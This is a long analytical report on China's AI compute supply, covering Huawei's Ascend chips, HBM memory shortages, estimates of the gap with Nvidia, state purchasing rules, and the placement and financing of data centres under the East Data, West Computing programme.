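Huawei does not seem to expect Chinese memory suppliers to catch up soon. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), it has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. That request suggests that Huawei lacks a secure supply. Both Korean firms say they comply with the export rules. Stan's account comes from an article in The Information, which relied on smugglers, customers and other people in the trade and gave no figures for the volume.

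Huawei is also designing HBM. *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (すまほん!!, 2026) reported that the draft programme of a February 2027 chip conference lists a Huawei paper on a stack with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the current industry standard for HBM4. Huawei bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks. This is efficient if nearly all the dies work, but one bad die that can't be repaired ruins the whole stack. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer were good and the rest couldn't be repaired, only 59 percent of the stacks would work. The paper is evidence of engineering skill, but it gives little indication of how many stacks Huawei can get made.

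CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Ordinary memory is scarce worldwide, and CXMT's gross margin on its main business was about 85 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Moving wafers to HBM, where most of the product may fail, leaves fewer for ordinary memory, which sells easily. The prospectus for CXMT's July stock-market listing included no HBM project. If the state wants HBM faster than the market would supply it, one of the few useful things it can do immediately is persuade CXMT to give up some of that profit.

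### Estimates of the gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by adding up its sources of memory, assigning each to the chip it fits, and converting the chips into H100-equivalents by peak speed. The 1.5 million Ascend chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. The 5.9 million accelerators Epoch AI expects from Nvidia come to 23 million, because each is much faster. Huawei's share is therefore just under 4 percent, or 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range.

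In a separate calculation, Epoch AI counts only CXMT's HBM, leaving out foreign HBM and the slower memory. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, and that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM at first, falling to 65 percent as other designers compete for it. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

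Memory accounts for less of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei by 2028, and compute per gigabyte accounts for more. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 its advantage in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it still produces about 100 times as much. More memory would help Huawei greatly now and somewhat less each year after that.

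McGuire used a simpler method in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He multiplied the chip speeds in Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps by assumed production, with a median and a deliberately generous case for Huawei. He was arguing for keeping the export controls, and wrote in December 2025, after Washington announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

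| | Epoch AI | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei accelerators, 2025 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei accelerators, 2026 | 1.5 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Nvidia accelerators, 2026 | 5.9 million | 6.75 million | 6.75 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | Under 4 percent | Under 3 percent | About 4 percent |

McGuire expects the share to fall to 1 percent in 2027 in his median case and 2 percent in his high case. His high case for 2025, which he called very aggressive, turned out to match Epoch AI's ordinary estimate. He therefore probably underestimated Huawei's output, but Nvidia's lead is so large that doubling that output hardly changes the conclusion.

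The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for the wafer figures that matter most, and McGuire cites the firm too. All of the estimates compare peak speeds, which probably overstates how well Huawei's chips compare, because its less mature software leaves more of each chip idle. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance, less than the roughly 80 percent its specifications imply.

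Chinese chip production alone also seems too small to explain the rise in the official count of China's computing capacity. That count rose by 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production at about 80 percent, which implies 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all Chinese makers over the full year. They probably made less than half of that, or under 550,000, in the first six months, because Huawei expected most 950PR shipments in the second half. The rest of the official increase could be foreign chips, older machines that operators registered late, or exaggeration.

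### The case for a faster rise

Huawei's supporters can point out that its chip roadmap is ahead of schedule. In September 2026 the company moved the Ascend 960DT up by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum*. On paper the chip will match an H100, with 2 quadrillion calculations a second in FP8, a format half the size of FP16. It will have 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*. Huawei plans a new generation every year until 2029, most about twice as fast as the last.

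An early launch does not increase the supply of HBM, however. Epoch AI thinks that the 950DTs of 2026 carry 96 gigabytes each. The memory for 240,000 of them would equip only 80,000 of the 960DT. Although each 960DT is twice as fast, the smaller number of chips would provide a third less compute in total. The much higher bandwidth of each chip suits inference, but the new model makes the HBM shortage worse.

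Huawei has also responded by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips and reaches about 300 PFLOPS, but uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. The next design, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, says clusters of up to 100,000 chips will soon be possible, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

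Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in systems that link many chips, such as its SuperPoD. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. In the SuperPoD, neighbouring chips have fast links, but traffic between distant ones passes through shared connections that can become congested. This matters less for some jobs. For example, many new models contain a large number of small "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model plenty of memory, and most of the messages between them are tiny.

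Epoch AI's estimated 2026 supply of 950DTs would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips, half the estimated supply, in Inner Mongolia.

New factories are a better reason for optimism because they would make the missing parts. CXMT is building a memory plant in Shanghai with two to three times the capacity of its main base in Hefei. It is also building a plant to stack and package HBM, which will cost at least 17.1 billion yuan (about 2.5 billion dollars) and which it hopes to finish by the end of 2026. Together, its projects could take it from about 300,000 wafers a month to more than 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC aims to increase its 7 nm- and 5 nm-class output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei is adding two dedicated chip factories, whose ownership is unclear.

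Epoch AI tested an optimistic version of this expansion, in which Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. Epoch AI presents this as proof that the gap will persist, and it probably will. But one year of such production would also add more than five times China's official total for June 2026, which is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents on paper. A country can be well behind the leader and still have enough compute to put AI into most of its industries. The comparison with Nvidia's customers matters more for frontier training, where the largest runs keep growing.

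The gap is also smaller when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the bandwidth it shipped would equal 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. The smaller gap in bandwidth again favours inference over training.

### Orders and incentives to buy Chinese chips

The state can decide which chips many data centres buy, although it cannot raise CXMT's yield by decree. It began with a quota that required publicly owned data centres to obtain more than half of their chips from Chinese makers, according to an August 2025 report in the South China Morning Post. The quota grew out of earlier guidelines in Shanghai.

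Within months, a stricter rule required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese accelerators, Reuters reported in November 2025. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel any orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. State money is common in Chinese data centres, so the rule closed a large part of the market to Nvidia.

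Private companies have faced less formal pressure. Officials discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H20, and by May 2026 they had told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. This contradicted the American licences for the H200, which required buyers to use the chips inside China, and no licensed H200s had arrived by then. McGuire thinks China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, since it was hardly in a position to turn any away. The later rules weaken that reading because they made builders remove chips they already owned, which a government would not need to do if it were only bargaining.

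The authorities have also given security approval to nine Chinese AI chips. This probably matters most to cautious state buyers, who can choose an approved chip without having to defend the decision. A draft national plan for data centres goes further than the 2025 quota and would give domestic suppliers an 80 percent share.

A quota has an awkward effect when the domestic product is scarce. If at least half of a data centre's chips must be Chinese, it can install no more than one foreign chip for each Chinese one. At 80 percent, it can install one for every four. The shortage of Ascends would then limit the number of foreign chips too, even if Washington allowed unlimited sales. In the short run the 80 percent rule would hold total purchases to 1.25 times the Chinese supply, compared with twice the supply under the older quota. (This assumes that officials count chips rather than their speed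 or value.)

Electricity subsidies lower the cost of running Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used them. Companies had complained about the cost, because Chinese chips needed 30–50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to do the same work. At the full discount, the electricity for that work would cost 25–35 percent less than on an unsubsidized H20. The subsidy also rewards data centres for using less efficient chips, which is easier to justify in regions with spare wind and solar power.

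These measures make sense in the long term because a chip designer with assured customers can commit to expensive production years ahead, and more users find more faults in its software. Private demand would have brought some of these customers and users without the measures. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with software adapted to Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware attributes much of the later rush to buy the 950PR to that release. Huawei expected about 12 billion dollars in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from 7.5 billion the year before, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

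### What happened to prices

If demand for chips rises while supply stays fixed, buyers bid up the price without getting more chips overall. The autumn of 2026 was a fairly good test of this. The figures below come from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, as reported in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

| Chip | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 |
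|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 170,000–210,000 yuan in July, by calculation | Above 250,000 yuan |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Above 80,000 yuan |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Above 110,000 yuan |
| Cambricon 690 (not formally launched) | Undisclosed, in July | 20–30 percent higher |

Two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar price increases. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not announced any price rise and warned investors about market rumours, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026), but this does not rule out an unannounced rise.

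The 950DT's price of 250,000 yuan, or about 37,000 dollars, greatly weakens the case that it is a bargain. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about 20,000 dollars for the 950DT, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At the 950DT's actual price, the B300 offers more than six times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Huawei can charge this much because Chinese buyers cannot simply switch to the B300.

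Rising memory costs explain part of the increase. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan said one unit of HBM3E had gone from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, four units would cost about $16,000, or over 40 percent of the price of a 950DT. Memory is scarce everywhere, so Beijing's purchasing rules cannot be the only cause. The American manufacturer Micron expects supply to stay tight beyond 2027.

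Huawei bought much of the memory for the 910C in 2024, before the shortage, yet the price of the finished board rose by more than a fifth. The cost of that memory cannot have driven the increase. Huawei could charge more because buyers had few alternatives and the state's rules had removed some of those.

More money did not produce many more chips in the short run. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips for the year, partly by handing over chips it had meant to use itself. When supply is this limited, a subsidy that helps one buyer may leave another without chips. Higher prices also reduced what public money could buy. A billion yuan bought about 16,700 of the 950PR chips in January and at most 12,500 in September.

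High prices do bring in supply over a longer period. CXMT is starting HBM3E production even though most of its output may be unusable, which makes sense only if customers will pay enough to cover the waste. Guaranteed demand can therefore speed up investment in scarce memory, provided that the firm making it gets enough of the profit. Much of that profit now goes to resellers of foreign memory, who are not building factories in China.

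### Chip funds and lithography

The central government has invested in chipmaking through a series of national funds since 2014. The third, usually called Big Fund III, opened in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about 50 billion dollars) and put 2 billion dollars into CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. CXMT earned almost ten times that amount, 132 billion yuan (19.6 billion dollars), in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same period of 2025. State funding helped it survive long enough to profit from the shortage, but it can now pay for much of its own expansion. The funds matter more to firms that cannot yet do so, such as SwaySure, a state-backed memory company in Shenzhen with an unfinished factory.

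Spending has done less to replace foreign lithography machines. Global Times reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese manufacturer, displayed a model of a new machine in November 2026 and said its equipment had processed more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories. The new machine is a "dry" system, with air between the lens and the wafer. Factories use dry machines for the coarser layers of a chip. The finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip require immersion machines, which put water in that gap to sharpen the image, and SMIC still depends on foreign immersion machines.

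A more ambitious project aims to build an EUV lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former engineers of the Dutch manufacturer ASML, had completed a prototype early that year in a state programme that Huawei helped to coordinate. The machine could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, SMIC would need many reliable machines before they affected its output. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce a useful supply of advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

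Huawei's alternative is to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area without printing them smaller, and China can still import most of the bonding tools. But stacking lowers yield, because a stack works only if both dies do. If 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will, before counting bonding failures. At the same defect rate, only 1 to 2 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre accelerator dies would work. Huawei is therefore practising on phone chips and does not plan a stacked Ascend accelerator until 2030.

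EUV and LogicFolding are meant to make each chip faster and would not relieve the memory shortage of 2026. Epoch AI expects chip speed to become a growing part of Huawei's problem from about 2028, when CXMT should be making much more HBM. Until then, the number of new Chinese accelerators in data centres will depend mainly on how quickly CXMT can improve its yield and how much foreign memory still reaches China.

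## Placing and paying for data centres

AI accelerators need data centres that can power and cool them. The East Data, West Computing programme steers the construction of these centres towards eight regional hubs and ten clusters inside them. A cluster is an area set aside for large data centres, and a hub is the wider region that plans and connects the clusters. In *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian defence think tank, Hanso (2025) calls the programme China's fourth national transfer scheme, after three that move water north, electricity east and gas east.

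Three of the hubs surround the richest coastal cities, although the name suggests a move to the far west. A fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, western cities with more than 50 million people between them. The last column of the table uses CAICT data from 2025, which Irene and Nick summarized.

| Hub | Clusters | Provinces and cities in the national top ten for computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
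| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Hebei, Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Jiangsu, Shanghai, Zhejiang |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau | Shaoguan | Guangdong |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | None |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Guizhou |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Inner Mongolia |
| Gansu | Qingyang | None |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | None |

Hub status brings political attention. Each hub set up a group to oversee construction, and senior provincial officials lead the groups in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and the Yangtze Delta. Developers can therefore turn to a powerful official when a land permit or grid connection is late. State telecom operators also lay long-distance fibre to the clusters, and some cities there got their first direct trunk connections in 2026, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs*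 (2026). Direct investment was modest at first, totalling 43.5 billion yuan (about 6.4 billion dollars) across the eight hubs by August 2024, an average of roughly 5.4 billion yuan per hub.

### Which work can move west

Distance adds little delay, because light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond. Ulanqab is about 350 kilometres from Beijing, so a round trip takes at least 3.5 milliseconds, which is consistent with the official claim of under 5. From a site 1,500 kilometres away the minimum is 15 milliseconds, still within the 20-millisecond target that planners set in 2021. A chatbot user would not notice either delay, because the model takes much longer to answer. Distant sites therefore suit most inference, as well as film rendering, backups and any training run that fits inside one site. Controlling a robot in real time may require a closer site.

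Moving training data is harder, because a petabyte takes more than nine days to send at 10 gigabits a second. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the distance between data and compute is one reason matching jobs to machines is so complicated. But sending data is getting cheaper. Fang Lei, of the computing company Jiuzhang, told the same newspaper that leasing a fast line between regions could once cost more than a million yuan a year and now costs 200,000–300,000. Fang sells computing time and benefits if customers believe distance no longer matters, but a price cut that large would remove a real obstacle for smaller firms.

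### Cheap power and cold air

Cheap electricity is the west's main attraction for data centres. Zhang Jianxue, a manager at China Mobile's data centre in Inner Mongolia, put the full price there at about 0.33 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Global Times, compared with 0.76–0.80 yuan around Beijing and in the Yangtze Delta. Xinhua gives a similar price for Inner Mongolia's renewable power, 0.35 yuan. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). At eastern prices, the same electricity would have cost about 1.8–1.9 billion yuan more.

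Cold air reduces the electricity a site needs. In Inner Mongolia, outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months of the year. Engineers measure the benefit with power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. China's largest sites averaged 1.34 at the end of 2025, according to National Data Administration figures that Global Times reported. For every 100 units of electricity their computers used, these sites used another 34 for cooling and other overheads. A cold site at 1.2 would need about 10 percent less electricity for the same computing.

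Inner Mongolia also has a dedicated line that carries wind and solar power to a computing cluster without using the public grid. The first phase, rated at 360 megawatts, can deliver more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year. Because output falls at night and when the wind drops, that is an average of only 80 megawatts, a fifth of what a 400-megawatt data centre needs at full load. The operator, Huadian, plans to finish two more phases by the end of 2026, but a data centre that must run through calm nights will still need the grid or very large batteries.

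Central policy gives operators another reason to go where renewable power is plentiful. Data centres must get 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of the decade, AFP reported from Guizhou in August 2026. They also buy wind and solar power that might otherwise go to waste.

### How much electricity matters to the total cost

The NDRC justified the programme partly by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data centre's operating cost. Irene and Nick cite their ChinaTalk colleague Aqib Zakaria, who estimates that electricity is about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt site over three years. Both figures can be true because operating cost excludes the chips and the building.

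Suppose a site costs 100 yuan over three years and 5 yuan of that goes to electricity. If electricity is 70 percent of operating cost, operating cost is 5 ÷ 0.7, or about 7 yuan. The other 93 yuan pay for chips, other equipment and construction. The table shows what happens if the site moves from an eastern electricity price of 0.78 yuan per kilowatt-hour to 0.33 and nothing else changes.

| Cost over three years | In the east | In Inner Mongolia |
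|---|---|---|
| Chips, other equipment and construction | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Electricity | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Other operating costs | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Total | 100 | 97.1 |

Moving data centres west cuts operating cost by 40 percent but total cost by only 3 percent. If Zakaria's 5 percent figure is already based on cheap western power, the saving in total cost rises to about 6 percent.

Even a 3 percent saving can be a lot of money. Running a 400-megawatt site at full load for three years would cost about 4.7 billion yuan (700 million dollars) less in electricity in Inner Mongolia than in the east. But an owner can easily lose that saving by leaving expensive chips idle. With a 3 percent saving, a western site has to keep its chips busy at least 68 percent of the time to produce computing as cheaply as an eastern site at 70 percent.

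The 70 percent figure is more useful for a company that rents halls to customers who bring their own servers, because that company does not buy the chips. It also suited the ordinary data centres of 2022 better than an AI centre full of accelerators. If the owner keeps the chips for six years, electricity's share in this example rises from 5 to about 9 percent. Electricity also matters more for Chinese accelerators, because they need more power to do the same work. Still, Irene and Nick are right that cheap electricity alone is a weak reason to put an AI data centre far from its users.

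### Where companies built

Only two of the ten provinces and cities on CAICT's list, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, are in the west. Two others, Shanxi and Shandong, are not part of any hub. Irene and Nick conclude that builders mostly chose cheap land on the outskirts of rich eastern cities, as companies do in other countries, and that the programme's name is therefore misleading.

The list was probably out of date by late 2026. It omits Gansu, where the city of Qingyang claimed more than 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, about 7 percent of the national AI total. Inner Mongolia had about a seventh of the national total in May 2026. If these official counts are right, two of the four remote hubs together had roughly a fifth of China's AI compute, which is a substantial shift, though most of the capacity was still elsewhere.

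Data centre placement favours eastern China partly because most of the roughly one thousand AI companies behind the surge in demand are there. Many of them hesitate to send their work hundreds of kilometres away, and they can usually rent capacity closer by.

Data centres also need electricians, cooling specialists and network engineers who can reach a fault quickly. A 2021 industry report that Irene and Nick cite found 87.5 percent of China's data-centre specialists in the north, east and south of the country. This puts Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou at a greater disadvantage than Inner Mongolia, which Chinese statistics usually group with the north. According to China Information News (2026), a newspaper of the national statistics bureau, the regional capital, Hohhot, has most of Inner Mongolia's universities and says it has trained more than 20,000 people for computing jobs, many of whom stayed.

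Some early builders also put up data centres poorly suited to AI. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's finding that older data centres often cannot house AI servers, which draw far more power per rack, and are expensive to convert. At Zhongwei, in Ningxia, builders have raised the height of new server rooms from about 5 metres to 7.5 because AI servers there need more than 200 times as many optical fibres as ordinary ones. Some of China's empty racks may therefore never hold accelerators. The government launched the programme nine months before ChatGPT appeared, which gave the hubs land and cables in time for the AI boom but also encouraged some of them to build for earlier kinds of computing demand.

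### The growth of Inner Mongolia

The best evidence for the programme comes from Inner Mongolia. Its total computing capacity rose from 315 EFLOPS in May 2026 to 363 in August, nearly four times the level of less than two years earlier. The national change of number format probably does not explain this growth. The earlier level was about 91 EFLOPS, which in the old format would have equalled the whole country's official AI capacity at the end of 2024, so the region must already have been using the newer format.

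National AI capacity roughly tripled between 2024 and June 2026, judging by IDC's figure for the first date and the ministry's for the second. Inner Mongolia's capacity therefore grew faster than average, but most of that growth was part of a boom across nearly every region.

Construction is fast. In the autumn of 2026, one development zone in Ulanqab had 22 computing projects under way and nearly 30,000 construction workers on site. The city had signed 109 projects by October, according to CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres*. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* cites CNN's count of almost 90 planned centres and its finding that most of one densely built park went up in two years. At Horinger, near Hohhot, builders were working on more than 30 data centres within a three-kilometre radius.

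The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. It says the site can support a million accelerators, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). If each were half as fast as an H100, together they would provide about 495 EFLOPS, more than the whole region reported that month. A million is also two-thirds of the Ascend accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Envision may eventually fill the campus, but it opened the site long before that many chips were available.

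Chinese experts quoted in the same article credit the state for this growth, with some justification. Envision named Ulanqab's place in a national hub among its reasons for going there. Officials had prepared land, power and fibre before the companies arrived, and the companies then invested their own money, which suggests they expected the halls to be used. Irene and Nick's charge that the programme is "fake" is too strong for Inner Mongolia. But Ulanqab has both cheap power and a location only a four-hour drive from Beijing. Its success is much weaker evidence for sites in Gansu or Ningxia, which have cheap power but no such city nearby.

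Land costs developers very little by comparison with chips. Zhang Zhiyong, a potato farmer outside Ulanqab, told CNA that he received more than 200,000 yuan for about 0.7 hectares. At that rate, the 73 hectares that the data-centre company VNET plans to use in the city would cost about 21 million yuan, the price of some 84 Ascend 950DT cards in September 2026. (Developers may pay the local government more than the farmer receives.)

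Local people have few ways to stop a project. The authorities tightly control dissent, especially over central policy, which helps explain why Chinese data centres avoid the disputes that delay American and European ones. Most of the residents reporters interviewed welcomed the extra trade. Water may be a more lasting constraint, since the area around Ulanqab is prone to drought. When Xi Jinping visited in October, he asked for computing to be coordinated with water as well as electricity, according to Xinhua.

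### Who pays

Local governments, state telecom operators, private companies and the central government fund China's data centres, and each can lose its money in a different way.

Local governments offer land, subsidies and investment funds. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including help with customers' bills, and has created a 3-billion-yuan fund for new information technology. At the September price, the whole fund would buy about 12,000 Ascend 950DTs, enough for one large training cluster, leaving nothing for the building. Companies in favoured industries across western China can also pay corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of the usual 25.

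Some cities go further and build the centre themselves, usually through a city-owned company that borrows the money, builds the halls and buys the chips. Customers' fees are meant to repay the loan, but if customers don't come, the company still has to pay for power, maintenance and interest, and the city may have to rescue it. Lenders know this and may fund a poor project because they trust the city to back it.

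Debts of this kind often do not appear in a local government's official accounts. Chinese officials call them hidden debt and put the total at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 and 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Local governments still owe much of the difference, because Beijing has been replacing hidden debt with official local-government bonds, which are easier to repay.

The telecom operators have steadier finances because millions of phone and internet customers pay them every month. China Mobile plans to triple its AI computing capacity by 2028 using Chinese chips, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*. An operator that owns both the fibre and the data centres can accept a low return on a remote site if the site brings more traffic to its network. This flexibility makes operators useful to planners, but it also lets them hide a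 bad investment for longer than a private landlord could.

Private companies have the strongest reason to avoid empty data centres, and their problem has been getting enough chips. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, less than it had planned, because it could not buy enough accelerators.

### The plan for 2 trillion yuan

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a much larger central programme. Its unnamed sources said the programme would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and link them by 2028. The money would come mainly from state investment funds and government debt, including special bonds that typically run for more than ten years. Bank loans and private capital would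 supply the rest. The total excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and adding the power grid would raise it to at least 5 trillion yuan.

The sources said discussions were at an early stage and details could change. Avcioglu (2026), reporting for Turkey's Anadolu Agency the same day, noted that neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry had announced such a programme. Neither appears to have confirmed it by late November.

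Officials have since given a different figure. In July, Jiang Yi cited 4 trillion yuan of direct investment by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The two figures may be compatible, because Bloomberg's 2 trillion excludes private firms, which could account for the other 2 trillion. Jiang also said that most of the investment comes from companies, but officials could count the state operators' spending as company investment even if government bonds paid for much of it.

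Some of the money will certainly be public. In May the NDRC said it would use government funds and "new-type policy financial instruments" for the six networks (Xu, 2026, in *NDRC*). Through these instruments, state policy banks supply some of a project's initial capital so that commercial banks will lend the rest. The commission also promised help with land and environmental approvals, but it did not say how much of the money would go to computing. The bond financing and the 2028 date still rest on Bloomberg's sources.

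Even if the plan goes ahead in full, chip supply may limit how fast the operators can spend the money. Two trillion yuan over five years is 400 billion a year. If half went on accelerators, the operators could buy 800,000 Ascend 950DTs a year at the September price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 of them in 2026. Until production catches up, the operators could build halls and power lines early and wait for chips, or bid against private companies for the available chips.

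Long-term bonds also suit a data centre's buildings and power lines, which can earn money for decades, better than its chips. An accelerator may be out of date in four or five years, when a 20-year bond still has 15 years to run. If the government uses such bonds to buy chips, it will still be paying for the first set while it buys the third or fourth. Central funding would not remove this mismatch, but the central government can carry the cost more easily than Guizhou can, which is a good argument for letting it pay.

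### Competition among provinces

A central plan fails if the provinces all compete for the same customers. Suppose five provinces each build enough capacity to serve 40 percent of the eastern firms willing to send computing work elsewhere. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but together the five have twice the capacity those firms need. Local leaders still have good reason to build, because construction raises output and employment within a year or two, while the debt may fall due after they have moved to another post.

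Some places outside the hubs also offer subsidies. China Information News reports that Jiujiang, in the central province of Jiangxi, subsidizes both computing and electricity and has put 1.085 billion yuan of a 2-billion-yuan fund into power and computing projects. The national plan relies on cheap power to draw data centres to places like Inner Mongolia. When Jiujiang pays part of a data centre's electricity bill, it weakens that incentive and spreads investment across more places.

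Cooperation between regions can avoid some of this waste. Chongqing's city government published a plan in June 2026 to support computing bases in Xinjiang, a windy, sunny region in the far west, and to have 100 EFLOPS of AI capacity available for scheduling by 2027. The plan pairs Chongqing's customers with Xinjiang's electricity. But Xinjiang is not one of the eight hubs either, and every base there competes for chips with data centres that Gansu and Ningxia have already built.

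Guizhou has succeeded at attracting data centres without becoming much richer. It began early, has Huawei's largest data centre and is in CAICT's top ten. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade. But its wages grew more slowly than in all but one other province, according to DSET, a research institute in Taiwan whose figures AFP cites. DSET also ranked Guizhou 30th among Chinese provinces in 2024 for debt relative to revenue, one of the heaviest burdens in the country.

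Some of that debt came from Guizhou's heavy spending on other infrastructure, which the ranking does not separate from spending on data centres. The wage figures are more informative, because a data centre employs many people during construction and rather few afterwards. Most of its cost is for chips from elsewhere. A poor province can therefore provide land, power and credit for the national effort and get little tax revenue or employment in return. Even so, some residents near the Huawei site told AFP that they had better roads and more work close to home.

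The central leadership was worried about this by 2026. In May Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres in Hebei and Inner Mongolia and called for coordinated planning and "orderly development", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). Xi visited Ulanqab on 16 October. He called the programme an important decision of the Party leadership and told officials to run finished projects efficiently and complete later ones on schedule. He also warned against blind competition and development that ignored local conditions. Ginger River Review notes that he used the word "involution", the Chinese term for exhausting competition that benefits nobody.

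In late November *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, applied his warning to computing. It wrote that some localities had rushed to secure land and chips without finding out what customers needed, and that local-government companies had built centres with mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with new models. It warned that centres without business would drain local state capital and might create financial risks. It argued that markets should decide where the resources went. The criticism was unusually frank for a source inside the Party, and it largely agreed with what foreign critics had been saying.

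Xi's instruction to finish projects on time and avoid building too much will be hard to act on, because his published remarks set no limit for any province. Officials in Ulanqab can read them as support for all 109 of the city's signed projects, while officials in a weaker province can claim that their own projects are the orderly ones. The central government could decide which projects go ahead by refusing land, power or credit to particular sites, but it would then have to tell some provinces that the AI boom will happen elsewhere.

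## Linking data centres into one network

Users elsewhere in China can use a half-empty data centre in Gansu only if they can find it, send it work and pay for the result. The national computing network is meant to make this routine. But officials and companies use the word "pooling" for a range of systems, some much harder to build than others.

A directory lists the sites that have free accelerators and leaves the customer to choose one and make a deal. A scheduler chooses the site automatically and sends the whole job there. A joint job runs on several sites at once, which keep exchanging results over long-distance fibre. Liu Yunjie's plan to turn the country's machines into one immense computer requires joint jobs, but China has so far built mostly directories and schedulers.

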